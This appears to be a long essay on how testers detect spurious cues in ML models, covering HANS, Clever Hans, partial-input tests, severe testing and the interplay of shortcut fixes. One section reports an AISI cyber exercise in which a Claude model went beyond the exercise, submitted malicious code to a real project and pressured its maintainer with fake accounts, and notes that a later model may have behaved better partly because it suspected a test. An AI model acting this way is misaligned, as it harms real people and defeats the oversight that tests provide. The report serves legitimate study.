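A well-known targeted test shows where good guesses can come from. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models that decide whether one sentence implies another. For instance, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". The models had learned from MNLI, a collection of about 390,000 labelled sentence pairs, and did well on held-out pairs from it.

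McCoy and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on three shortcuts, all involving words that the two sentences share. They had reason to suspect this before running any test, because nearly all the relevant training examples supported the shortcuts.

| Suspected rule: answer "implied" if the second sentence... | An example where the rule fails | Training pairs that support it | Training pairs that contradict it |
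|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first (*lexical overlap*) | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| is an unbroken stretch of the first (*subsequence*) | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the first (*constituent*) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

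Even the 261 contradicting pairs might not have taught a model to drop the overlap rule. In 133 of them, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, so a model could have kept the rule and added an exception for "not". The second reason for suspicion was the design of the models. One of the four, for example, treated each sentence as a collection of words in no particular order.

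The researchers then built a test set called HANS. For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000. A model that follows the rules should get nearly everything right in one half of HANS and nearly everything wrong in the other.

All four models did roughly that. They were almost always right when the second sentence followed from the first. When it didn't, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT, the strongest, scored 0% on pairs where the only change was that the subject and object were swapped, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

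To interpret these scores, McCoy and colleagues had to rule out other explanations. A model might have judged absurd sentences by their plausibility, so the researchers chose nouns and verbs that made sense in any arrangement. They also tested people, to check that the sentences weren't just too hard. The 95 people recruited online averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. The online participants were about equally accurate whether or not the second sentence followed from the first, which suggests that they weren't using the suspected rules. Each check also began with a guess, this time about what else could explain a low score.

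The guesses didn't have to be exact to reveal the problem. The constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule, which is a special case of the overlap rule, so a tester who suspected only that the models pay too much attention to shared words could have found the failure. The finer distinctions helped locate it. One model that received each sentence's grammatical structure did better than the others on the subsequence examples, where the shared words don't form a grammatical unit.

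When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples similar to those in HANS to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. They then repeated the experiment with some types of example left out of the added data. BERT handled some of the missing types well, but it scored 0% on examples where a passive sentence did imply the second sentence. The researchers think it may have learned that a passive sentence never implies the second one, because that was true of every passive example in the added data. The data added to remove a suspected shortcut had apparently created another, which nobody had suspected when designing HANS.

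HANS is now mainly of historical interest, but later scores show how long the weakness lasted. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with standard training scores 52.4% overall, and between about 1% and 10% on the three groups of examples where the rules fail. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) trained newer models on a small part of MNLI. On the examples where the rules fail, its method raised a LLaMA model's accuracy from 39.2% to 47.5% and a Qwen model's from 45.1% to 50.3%. *C2PO* (2025) reports an overall score of 65.1% for GPT-4 and 99.6% for a DeepSeek-based model trained with its method to avoid shortcuts. But that model scored only 65.9% on MNLI itself, against 80.1% for GPT-4. An almost perfect score on HANS is good evidence that a model doesn't follow the three suspected rules, but it isn't evidence that the model is generally good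 at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### A suspected factor that made no difference

McCoy and colleagues' results matched their suspicions. A recent investigation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows what a tester can learn when changing the suspected factor has no effect. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and in nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that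 no real-world harm resulted.

During the exercise, the model had called the people it was attacking "personas", so it may have attacked them because it thought they were simulated. If so, telling it that the maintainer was real should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They started each replay from the model's summary of its earlier work, when it was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and then added between 0 and 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification.

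The attack rate didn't fall. Even with all 16 clarifications, the model continued the attack in every replay. But when the researchers separately asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the exercise, it usually answered correctly once it had about four or more clarifications. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the attack rate was robust to the number of clarifications from 0 to 16, though in this case robustness was undesirable.

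This counterfactual test of one suspected factor clearly showed that the attacks in these replays didn't depend on a lack of information about the maintainer, but it didn't identify what caused them. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion allows the model to finish its task. They call their evidence relatively indirect, and they lacked the information about training needed to check this explanation.

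The result also depends on what the researchers changed, which was the summary's description of the maintainer. This may not have changed what the model concluded while working. In some replays, it still described the maintainer as simulated despite the clarifications. Not having been told that the target is real is therefore a poor explanation for the model's attacks, but it could still attack because its own reasoning leads it to conclude that the target is simulated. These two explanations are easy to confuse, but designing a test requires telling them apart.

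Another guess was more successful. When the researchers kept the 16 clarifications and added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays. Facts about the target had made no difference, so the explicit ban was a large improvement, though three attacks despite a ban is still worrying.

The investigation also shows why testers need assumptions about the conditions of use. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, never continued the attack in the replays. But its reasoning also showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. If a model behaves well because a situation looks like a test, its good results may not carry over to situations that don't look like one.

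### Relevance depends on a hypothesis

Philosophers of science have long argued that nobody can collect evidence without some idea of what it is evidence about. Carl Hempel gave a classic statement of this in *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966). He pointed out that a scientist can't begin by collecting all the facts, since there are infinitely many. Collecting all the facts relevant to a problem doesn't work either, because the problem alone doesn't determine which facts are relevant without a particular hypothesis about the answer.

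Hempel's main example was Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna in the 1840s who wanted to know why childbed fever killed many more women in one maternity division than in another. One suggestion was that a priest frightened the women by walking through the wards with a ringing bell on his way to dying patients. Semmelweis had the priest come silently by another route, but the deaths continued. He found a better hypothesis only after a student's scalpel wounded a colleague during an autopsy and the colleague died of a similar illness. He then suspected that doctors were carrying matter from corpses on their hands, and when he made them wash in chlorinated lime, deaths fell sharply. The priest's route was worth recording only because somebody had suggested fear as a cause. Changing the route ruled out that cause without revealing the real one, as with the clarifications in the AISI replays.

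*The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) argues that inference from data always needs background assumptions, even in machine learning, which some people hoped would be an exception because it finds patterns without starting from a theory. In successful scientific uses of machine learning, people supply these assumptions when they frame the problem, collect the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. On this view, a tester who claims to have no assumptions probably has some they haven't noticed.

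Tests can vary in countless ways, most of them useless, so making them as varied as possible doesn't remove the need to know which differences matter. As Freiesleben and Grote note, the philosopher Jonah Schupbach finds all the prevailing formal definitions of diverse evidence unsatisfactory. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), he proposes that a difference between tests matters when the new test can separate the favoured explanation from a rival that explains the earlier results equally well.

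After the test at hospital 1, "the model reads lungs" and "the model detects the marker" both explain a score of 95%. Hospital 3 has a different machine and older patients, but both explanations predict 95% there too. At hospital 2, the first predicts 95% and the second predicts 50%. Hospital 2 is therefore the more useful test for deciding between them, even if it resembles hospital 1 in every other way. If the rival explanation were that the model relied on some peculiarity of hospital 1's machine, hospital 3 would be the useful test.

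This argument is about choosing a test for a reason and interpreting its result. A test without a hypothesis can still reveal a failure. B would do badly at hospital 2 even if the hospital had taken part by chance, and undirected experiments, which vary conditions without any particular cue in mind, can succeed in the same way. But a tester without a rival explanation couldn't have known in advance that hospital 2 was a better choice than hospital 3, and wouldn't know afterwards why B had failed.

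### Suspecting a cue without explaining the model

Explanationists might say this proves them right. If testers need ideas about which features a model uses, it seems that they need some understanding of the model, and that reliabilists were wrong to say testing could replace that understanding.

The reliabilist can reasonably reply that suspecting a model uses a cue requires much less than knowing that it does, let alone explaining how the model works. A radiographer who wonders whether the model uses the markers doesn't even have to think that it probably does. If erasing the markers takes an afternoon and a mistake could kill a patient, a one-in-twenty chance that the model uses them is reason enough to try it.

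HANS supports this reply. McCoy and colleagues based their suspicions partly on counts of training examples and partly on what they knew about the models' designs, but they didn't trace how any trained model reached its answers. They point out that their test would work equally well on a system of hand-written rules, because it uses only the system's answers. The AISI replays also support the reply, because they tested a guess that the attacks depended on what the model had been told. The guess was wrong, so the investigators could not have known it to be true, but the test was still informative.

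An explanationist could answer that a suspicion is still a small conjectural explanation, and that testing is only as good as the testers' supply of conjectures. This is correct, and it counts against the strong version of the reliabilist's reply, because targeted tests need hypotheses. It doesn't count against the weak version, which already lets experts supply those hypotheses. Most of the experts' ideas come from knowledge of hospitals, grammar or restaurant reviews.

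When a test confirms a suspicion, the tester has part of an explanation. Once B's answer has flipped on all 500 marked films, the hospital knows that B relies on the marker and can predict which patients it will get wrong. The reliabilist can welcome this knowledge because it came from the test and wasn't needed to begin testing.

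## Is it enough to know where the legitimate information lies?

A radiographer who has never thought about metal markers still knows that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, and this is enough to design a test. If someone blacks out the lungs on all 1,000 films from hospital 1, model A loses the information it uses and does no better than guessing. Model B still gets 950 right, because the marker it uses is beside the patient.

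A *partial-input test* removes the legitimate information, which is the part of the input that the task is about, and checks whether the model still does better than chance.

### Clever Hans

A famous example of this reasoning is Hans, a Berlin horse who in 1904 seemed able to read, add and tell the time. His owner, a former mathematics teacher called von Osten, asked the questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with his foot. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes how investigators found out what Hans was doing.

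That September, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks. Different members watched von Osten's head, eyes and hands, and none saw a signal. They concluded that he wasn't using tricks or giving unintentional signs of any familiar kind. This left open the possibility that he was unintentionally giving an unfamiliar sign.

The commission also tried five problems that von Osten couldn't have solved himself. Another man, Schillings, gave Hans a number and left, and von Osten then came in and asked Hans to calculate with it. Hans usually tapped the original number instead of the answer. These results were hard to interpret, partly because Schillings had twice told Hans to repeat the number. Pfungst also suspected that Hans was responding to an onlooker who remembered the number.

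The psychologist Pfungst ran better trials that autumn, alternating problems that the questioner could answer with problems that nobody present could answer. For the sums, two people each whispered a number to Hans without hearing the other's.

| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when the questioner didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
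| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

For these trials, Pfungst had to assume only that a horse who can read needs to see the card and doesn't need a questioner who knows what is on it. He had to know who might be supplying the answer, but not how it reached Hans. Who might be supplying it was not always obvious. In one series, Hans got four of 14 calendar dates right although the questioner didn't know the answers, and it turned out that the horse's keeper knew them.

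Finding out which sense Hans was using required assumptions about the kind of cue. Pfungst planned to eliminate sight, hearing, smell and touch in turn, starting with sight, and he allowed for an unknown sense. Hans answered correctly in 6% of 35 trials when large blinders kept him from seeing the questioner, compared with 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner despite the blinders. Smaller blinders had given confusing results because Hans kept trying to look round them. In 39 of those trials, nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner, and he got 72% of them right. Counting them as trials without sight would have led to the conclusion that Hans didn't need to see.

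Pfungst found the cue only then, when he watched von Osten closely and noticed a tiny upward jerk of the head as Hans reached the right number. Carl Stumpf, who led the investigation, admitted that he had expected a faint whisper, because he didn't believe a horse could see movements that a circus manager missed. If the investigators had started by naming a cue and testing for it, they might well have chosen the wrong one.

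Pfungst confirmed the discovery with a counterfactual test. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but didn't move his head until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Hans also answered correctly when Pfungst didn't ask the question, which is a partial-input test in the strict sense. The trials in which the questioner didn't know the answer did the reverse, keeping the legitimate information and removing the possible leak. Hans failed these trials, which showed that he depended on the leak.

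### Sentences without their premises

In 2018 two groups applied partial-input tests to language inference, the task that HANS was later built to examine. Each example has two sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis. In the most common version, a model must predict whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The answer depends on how the sentences are related, so a model that is given only the hypothesis shouldn't do much better than one that always gives the most common answer.

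Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained models of this kind on ten datasets. On six of them, the models did better than always guessing the most common answer. On SNLI, a set of about 550,000 pairs, the model was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common answer. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67.0% on SNLI with a simple classifier that looked only at words and pairs of adjacent words.

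Neither group needed a list of suspicious words to get these scores. Gururangan and colleagues looked for the cues afterwards and traced them to how people had written the sentences. Paid workers had read a photo caption and written one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the false sentence, they often used "nobody" or "no", or said that somebody was sleeping. For the true one, they often replaced details with general words, such as "animal" for "dog", and may have got the idea from the example in their instructions, which did the same. Even "cat" was a sign of a false sentence, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs, and a tester would be unlikely to suspect that word in advance.

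These models are now old, but researchers still use the test. For instance, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains a hypothesis-only model as part of a method for making other models rely less on such cues.

### Chest X-rays without lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many papers reported models that diagnosed the disease from chest X-rays with very high accuracy. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) covered the centre of each X-ray with a black square that hid most of the lungs, then trained an image classifier to identify which of four public collections the X-ray came from.

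They measured its success by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With the largest square, the classifier could tell the COVID-19 collection from each of the other three with an AUC between 0.928 and 0.993.

This classifier recognised collections, not a disease, but a model in most of the papers could also score well just by recognising the source, because those papers had taken all their COVID-19 films from a single collection and their other films from elsewhere. In a second experiment, Maguolo and Nanni trained the classifier to distinguish COVID-19 films from those in two of the other collections and tested it with the third. Its AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.68. The systematic review *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (2020)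 later examined 61 studies of COVID-19 models for chest scans and found none of potential clinical use.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, found similar leaks in a single large Spanish collection, so mixing sources isn't the only cause. They blacked out a rectangle around the lungs and trained networks on what was left. These networks had an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had AUCs of 0.72 and 0.60, so those facts probably don't explain all of the networks' success.

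Even this test required some care about where the legitimate information is. Effusion can be visible outside the lungs, and blacking out the exact shape of the lungs leaves their outline visible, so the researchers also used rectangles. As a further check, they asked a radiology resident to read some of the films with the lungs removed. The resident found only 2 of 35 conditions, and one was an enlarged heart that was still in view. The networks were therefore probably using something that doctors don't treat as a sign of disease.

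### Questions without images

The same test is now common for models that answer questions about images. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models kept most of their accuracy without the images. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions and answers must have contained strong clues to the correct answers.

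Other benchmarks leak much less. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and only 5–9% without it. Leakage can also vary within one benchmark. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that removing the images lowered models' scores by up to 60 percentage points on some tasks, but Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout.

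A high score without the images doesn't necessarily mean that the questions leak their answers, because models can also guess correctly. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models on 4,751 questions without the images, and at least one model was right on 2,190 of them, or 46%. If five models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% of the time. The questions were a mixture of multiple-choice, yes/no and open-ended ones, so 76% isn't the right baseline for all of them, but the 46% is hard to interpret without a baseline. *DatBench* (2026) uses blind answers from 27 models to remove questions that can be answered without the image, and it sets a higher threshold for multiple choice because guessing works more often there.

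A low score can also be misleading. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a LLaVA model's accuracy fell from 94% to 50% when researchers removed the images. Without them, the model answered every question in the negative, and half of the correct answers were negative, so it would have scored 50% even if the wording of every question had given the answer away. Scores also depend on the instructions. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse on most kinds of question than when they simply left the image out. Training a new model on the reduced inputs avoids this problem, because the new model has no previously learned response to missing images, but it creates another.

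### A leak that the model may not use

Suppose a tester trains a new model, C, on films from hospital 1 with the lungs blacked out. C will learn to use the marker and score 95%. This proves that the films contain a cue, but it doesn't show whether A or B uses it. A hospital would therefore be wrong to reject A because of C's score.

Giving the blacked-out films to B itself is more informative, because it shows that B can answer without the lungs. It still doesn't show what B does with ordinary films. A model could use the lungs when they are visible and use the marker only when they are hidden.

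Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. On SNLI, their model was right 70% of the time with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. They chose examples that a model could get right by a shortcut, kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise the girl was in a green field, and in the new one she was in the Sahara.

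The model trained on both sentences usually changed to the new answer, whereas a model that ignored the premise would have kept its old one. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of change in the SNLI examples, but only 42% when the answer changed from "neither" to "implied", so the model wasn't free of the problem. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input scores are "agnostic warning signs", which seems right.

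Their method also lets a tester check what a model uses without having to name a cue. The tester changes the legitimate information and holds everything else fixed. With X-rays, the tester would paste healthy lungs into a marked film from a pneumonia patient. A's answer would change and B's wouldn't. It is hard to make the edit realistic and to be sure of the new right answer.

To learn which cue a model uses, the tester has to be more specific. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies models that look for the error in a record of another AI system's work. Its test moves one chosen cue elsewhere in the record and leaves the error in place, so any change in the model's answer must come from moving the cue.

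### Cues that a partial-input test misses

Data may still contain cues when a partial-input test finds none. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by planting a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Code word A in the premise meant "implied" if the hypothesis contained B, "contradicted" if it contained F and "neither" if it contained D. They arranged the other code words in the same way, so that no single word gave any information about the answer. A model therefore needs both sentences to use the code, but it can then get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

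Feng and colleagues then found a milder version in real data. A model that saw only the hypothesis got 70.1% on SNLI, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. With "camera" added, for example, the model correctly judged "The young boy is crying" to be false, apparently because people in photo captions tend to smile at cameras. One noun isn't enough to tell whether a boy is crying, so the cue is spurious, but a model can use it only if it sees part of both sentences.

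The shortcuts that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested with HANS are of this type, because a model that sees only one sentence can't tell which words the two sentences share. Partial-input tests had already exposed serious problems in language inference, but exposing these shortcuts required a more specific guess.

A cue can also be inside the legitimate region. Sourget and colleagues applied their method to photographs of the eye. Doctors use these to diagnose glaucoma by looking at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested without the disc had AUCs of 0.58 and 0.44, close to chance, and those given only the disc had an AUC of 0.78. One would hope for these results from networks that use the right information.

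But the researchers also suspected that the networks were using the size of the disc, which isn't a sign of glaucoma by itself. Doctors look at proportions within the disc. When the researchers varied the size of the visible area according to the diagnosis, the AUC of the networks given only the disc rose to 1.0 after the smallest change. The networks were apparently using the wrong feature of the right part of the image. Heat maps can miss this because they show which part of an image a model uses, but not which feature of that part. Likewise, if the technicians at hospital 1 had taped the marker over the patients' lungs, blacking out the lungs would have hidden it, and B would have done as badly as A.

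### When nobody knows where the information is

All of these tests require someone to know where the legitimate information is. In scientific discovery, that may be what people want to find out. Sourget and colleagues mention a 2021 study, *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, in which Hemelings and colleagues also removed the optic disc and still got good results. Hemelings and colleagues took this as evidence that the disease is visible elsewhere in the eye, though another tester might have taken it as evidence of a spurious cue.

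A high score without the disc is compatible with both interpretations. A real sign of glaucoma should also appear in photographs from other hospitals, but failure on such new data is not good evidence that a model had been using a spurious cue. Sourget and colleagues tested their own networks on complete photographs from another collection. Those trained without the disc had AUCs of about 0.5, but so did those trained on the disc alone, which certainly contains signs of glaucoma.

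### How much does the tester still have to guess?

Feng and colleagues describe partial-input testing as a form of hypothesis testing, in which the tester proposes that one part of the input reveals the answer. This is still a guess, but it is much less demanding than naming a cue. Suppose 15 of the 20 X-ray attributes from the earlier example lie outside the lungs, giving 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of values. Blacking out the lungs leaves all 15 attributes in place, so a model that relies on any of them, alone or together, can still do better than chance. So can a model that relies on attributes outside the lungs that nobody has listed.

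The assumption is also of a different kind, because it concerns pneumonia and not the model. In this it resembles a view about which changes should leave the right answer unchanged, so the weak version of the reliabilist's reply can easily accept it. For tasks such as reading X-rays, where people broadly agree on what counts as evidence, a tester can reveal many failures without suspecting their cause. But the tester can miss a cue that lies inside the lungs or works only in combination with them. To look for such cues, the tester needs a more specific idea of what the model might be using.

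## What does a passed test show about cues nobody listed?

In another invented example, a hospital is considering 1,000 X-ray models, all with excellent scores on held-out films. Of these, 500 are robust, meaning they use no spurious cue, and 300 use the metal marker. The other 200 use an *unlisted cue*, a spurious cue that no tester has thought of. A tester erases the markers and checks whether each model's answers stay the same.

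Robust models pass the test only 95% of the time, because clumsy erasing sometimes disturbs them. Models that use the marker still pass 5% of the time. Models that use an unlisted cue pass as often as robust models, 95% of the time, because erasing the marker leaves their cue in place.

| What the model uses | Models before the test | Chance of passing | Models that pass | Share of passing models |
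|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spurious cue | 500 | 95% | 475 | 70% |
| The marker | 300 | 5% | 15 | 2% |
| An unlisted cue | 200 | 95% | 190 | 28% |

The same arithmetic works for a single model. If the tester starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total chance of a pass is 0.475 + 0.015 + 0.19 = 0.68. Dividing each part by 0.68 gives the probabilities after a pass, which are about 0.70, 0.02 and 0.28.

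A pass nearly rules out reliance on the marker and raises the probability that the model is robust from 0.5 to 0.70. It also raises the probability that the model relies on an unlisted cue from 0.2 to 0.28, because the test removes most of the marker users and the other two groups make up a larger share of the models that remain. The odds that a model is robust rather than reliant on an unlisted cue are 2.5 to 1 both before and after the test. Even a perfect test for the marker would leave 500 robust models out of 700, or 71%, and repeating it would not raise that share.

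To do better, the tester needs a test that models with unlisted cues often fail. Films from another hospital might be one, since many things differ there besides the marker. If half of the 200 models with unlisted cues failed on the new films, and the other pass rates stayed the same, 81% of the passing models would be robust. So passing a broad test can be evidence against reliance on cues that nobody has listed. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the new films are to disturb those cues, which nobody can calculate for a cue they haven't thought of. The starting figure of 200 is also a guess.

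### Severe tests and unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Deborah Mayo puts this in a way that doesn't need starting probabilities. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe* test, one it would probably have failed if it were false.

Erasing the marker severely tests whether the model uses the marker, because a model that does would fail 95% of the time. It is a poor test of whether the model uses any spurious cue at all, since a model that uses an unlisted cue instead would fail only 5% of the time. A tester who reports only that the model "passed" therefore doesn't specify which claim the pass supports.

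Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, applies the severity requirement to methods for explaining models. Watson argues that most of these methods can't be severely tested because they come with no estimate of how often they go wrong. The same objection applies to robustness tests. A tester can estimate how often a flawed model would pass by training some models to use the marker and counting how many the test catches, but can't do this for a cue that isn't on the list.

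The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford has argued that such gaps are common in science. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among the candidates. *Exceeding Our Grasp* (Stanford, 2006) argues from history that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence and were later accepted. Darwin, for example, explained heredity by supposing that the parts of the body give off tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parents and offspring might be alike because both developed from the same inherited material.

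A tester also argues by elimination when they rule out the marker, the machine and the printed date, and conclude that the model must be using the lungs. The head movements that Clever Hans responded to and the word "cat" in the language-inference data show that testers can miss real cues, so they shouldn't start with a probability near zero for an unlisted cue. However, people remember these cases because they were surprising, so they are a poor guide to how often testers miss cues. A better guide would be the fraction of carefully tested models that later turned out to use a cue their testers had missed.

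### More films from the same place

People usually reduce uncertainty by collecting more data, and we can calculate how much this helps. If a model fails on 1% of cases, the chance that it passes all 300 of 300 random cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in those 300 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. With 3,000 cases and no failures, the limit is about 0.1%.

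The calculation applies only to the population the cases came from. At a fourth hospital, say, technicians put a marker on every film that shows pneumonia and on no others. Model B, the marker detector, gets all 300 of that hospital's films right, and the tester correctly concludes that B rarely fails there. But B still fails half the time at hospital 2, no matter how many films the tester adds from the fourth hospital.

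### Two worlds with the same data

In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result about what can't be determined from such data. They also turned their two-feature example into pictures of a handwritten 0 or 1 in red or green. Each picture has a label, which the digit's shape and colour both predict imperfectly. Half the pictures come from each of two sources, but nobody has recorded which source each came from.

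In one possible world, shape's link to the label is stable and colour's varies, and in the other the reverse is true.

| World | Feature | Matches label in source 1 | Matches label in source 2 | Matches label overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is stable | Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape is stable | Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Colour is stable | Shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Colour is stable | Colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

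The combined data are identical in the two worlds. Both features match the label in 63.75% of pictures, only the shape matches in 11.25%, only the colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Any procedure that uses only these pictures and labels must therefore give the same result in both worlds, and whichever feature it picks will be wrong in one of them.

Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested models on new pictures in which the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. A model trained the ordinary way was 80.1% accurate when colour was stable and 14.5% accurate when shape was. EIIL, a method that tries to infer the missing sources, scored 17.8% when colour was stable and 67.2% when shape was. It did better on the dataset with stable shape, which is the better known of the two, because its built-in assumptions happened to suit that dataset. A third method, which received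 the source of each picture, scored 84.7% when colour was stable and 66.4% when shape was.

The general theorem assumes that a causal process generated the data, and defines stable features as the direct causes of the label. It also assumes that the learner sees inputs and labels from several sources mixed together. For any such data with spurious features, another causal process would have produced the same data but with some of those spurious features stable. So no method can identify the stable features from the inputs and labels alone. A method also needs either an assumption, such as that models learn spurious cues first, or more information, such as when and where someone collected each example.

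The theorem is about training, and only part of it applies to testing. A tester who has only more of the same mixed data is in the learner's position, and no score calculated from those data can show which feature will remain reliable. But a tester can also do things the theorem doesn't allow the learner to do, such as recolouring a digit and running the model again. This shows whether the model uses colour, in either world. It doesn't show whether using colour is a mistake, which depends on the task and on what will change.

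The tester can also record which source each example came from. In the world where shape is stable, comparing the two sources would show that colour matches the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The tester doesn't need to suspect colour to look for models whose accuracy varies between sources. But this works only for cues that vary among the available sources, so comparing hospitals 1 and 3 would not expose the marker.

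### Fixing one cue can make another worse

Developers who find that a model uses a spurious cue usually try to train the model not to use it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that this can make the model rely on other cues, and that the usual evaluations mainly check whether it avoids the known ones.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, measured the effect with pictures of cars. The model had to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of the cars had a matching background, such as an alley or a forest road, and 95% had a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. After ordinary training, accuracy was 97.6% on pictures with the same mix of cues. It fell by 15.3 points when only the background was wrong for the car, by 11.2 points when only the object was wrong,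 and by 69.2 points when both were wrong. A tester who checked one cue at a time would have badly underestimated how far accuracy could fall.

The researchers then tried four methods that use labels for a cue to make a model rely on it less. With labels for only the objects, all four methods reduced the loss from a wrong object, but the loss from a wrong background grew by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. In the worst case it rose from 15.4 points to 60.2, while the loss from a wrong object disappeared. A developer who had listed only the objects would have concluded that the treatment had worked perfectly. Labels for only the backgrounds similarly reduced the loss from a wrong background and increased the loss from a wrong object. Labels for both cues reduced both losses but lowered ordinary accuracy somewhat.

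Li and colleagues also found a cue in the ImageNet photographs, which researchers had used for more than a decade. Many of the training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. When Li's team added a similar watermark to every test picture, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average drop across the models they tested was 10.7 points. In the ordinary test, where no picture of a carton had the watermark, ResNet-50 was right about only 48% of cartons. That was a clue, but researchers couldn't tell from a low score on one class out of 1,000 that they should look for a watermark. Training the model to rely less on texture, a known shortcut, slightly increased its reliance on the watermark by one measure.

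*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a simple model to explain when this happens. Each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount of support for the right answer. For example, the car itself might contribute 3 points, the background 2 and the object 4. The background and object count against the right answer when they don't match the car, and the model answers correctly if the total is above zero.

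- With a wrong object and a matching background, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the model is right.
- If developers remove its reliance on the background, the total for the same picture becomes 3 − 4 = −1, and the model is now wrong. The background had been compensating for the object.
- When both cues are wrong, the total rises from 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 to 3 − 4 = −1. The model is still wrong, but by less.

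Alavi proves that, in this simple setting, removing a cue never lowers accuracy in the worst group of cases, though it can lower accuracy in others. Developers also don't always need to remove every cue. If they remove reliance on the object instead, the worst total is 3 − 2 = 1, and the model is always right. This helps the reliabilist, because a list can be incomplete and still be good enough. But to know that it is, developers need to know that the legitimate features outweigh all the cues they haven't removed, including any they haven't listed.

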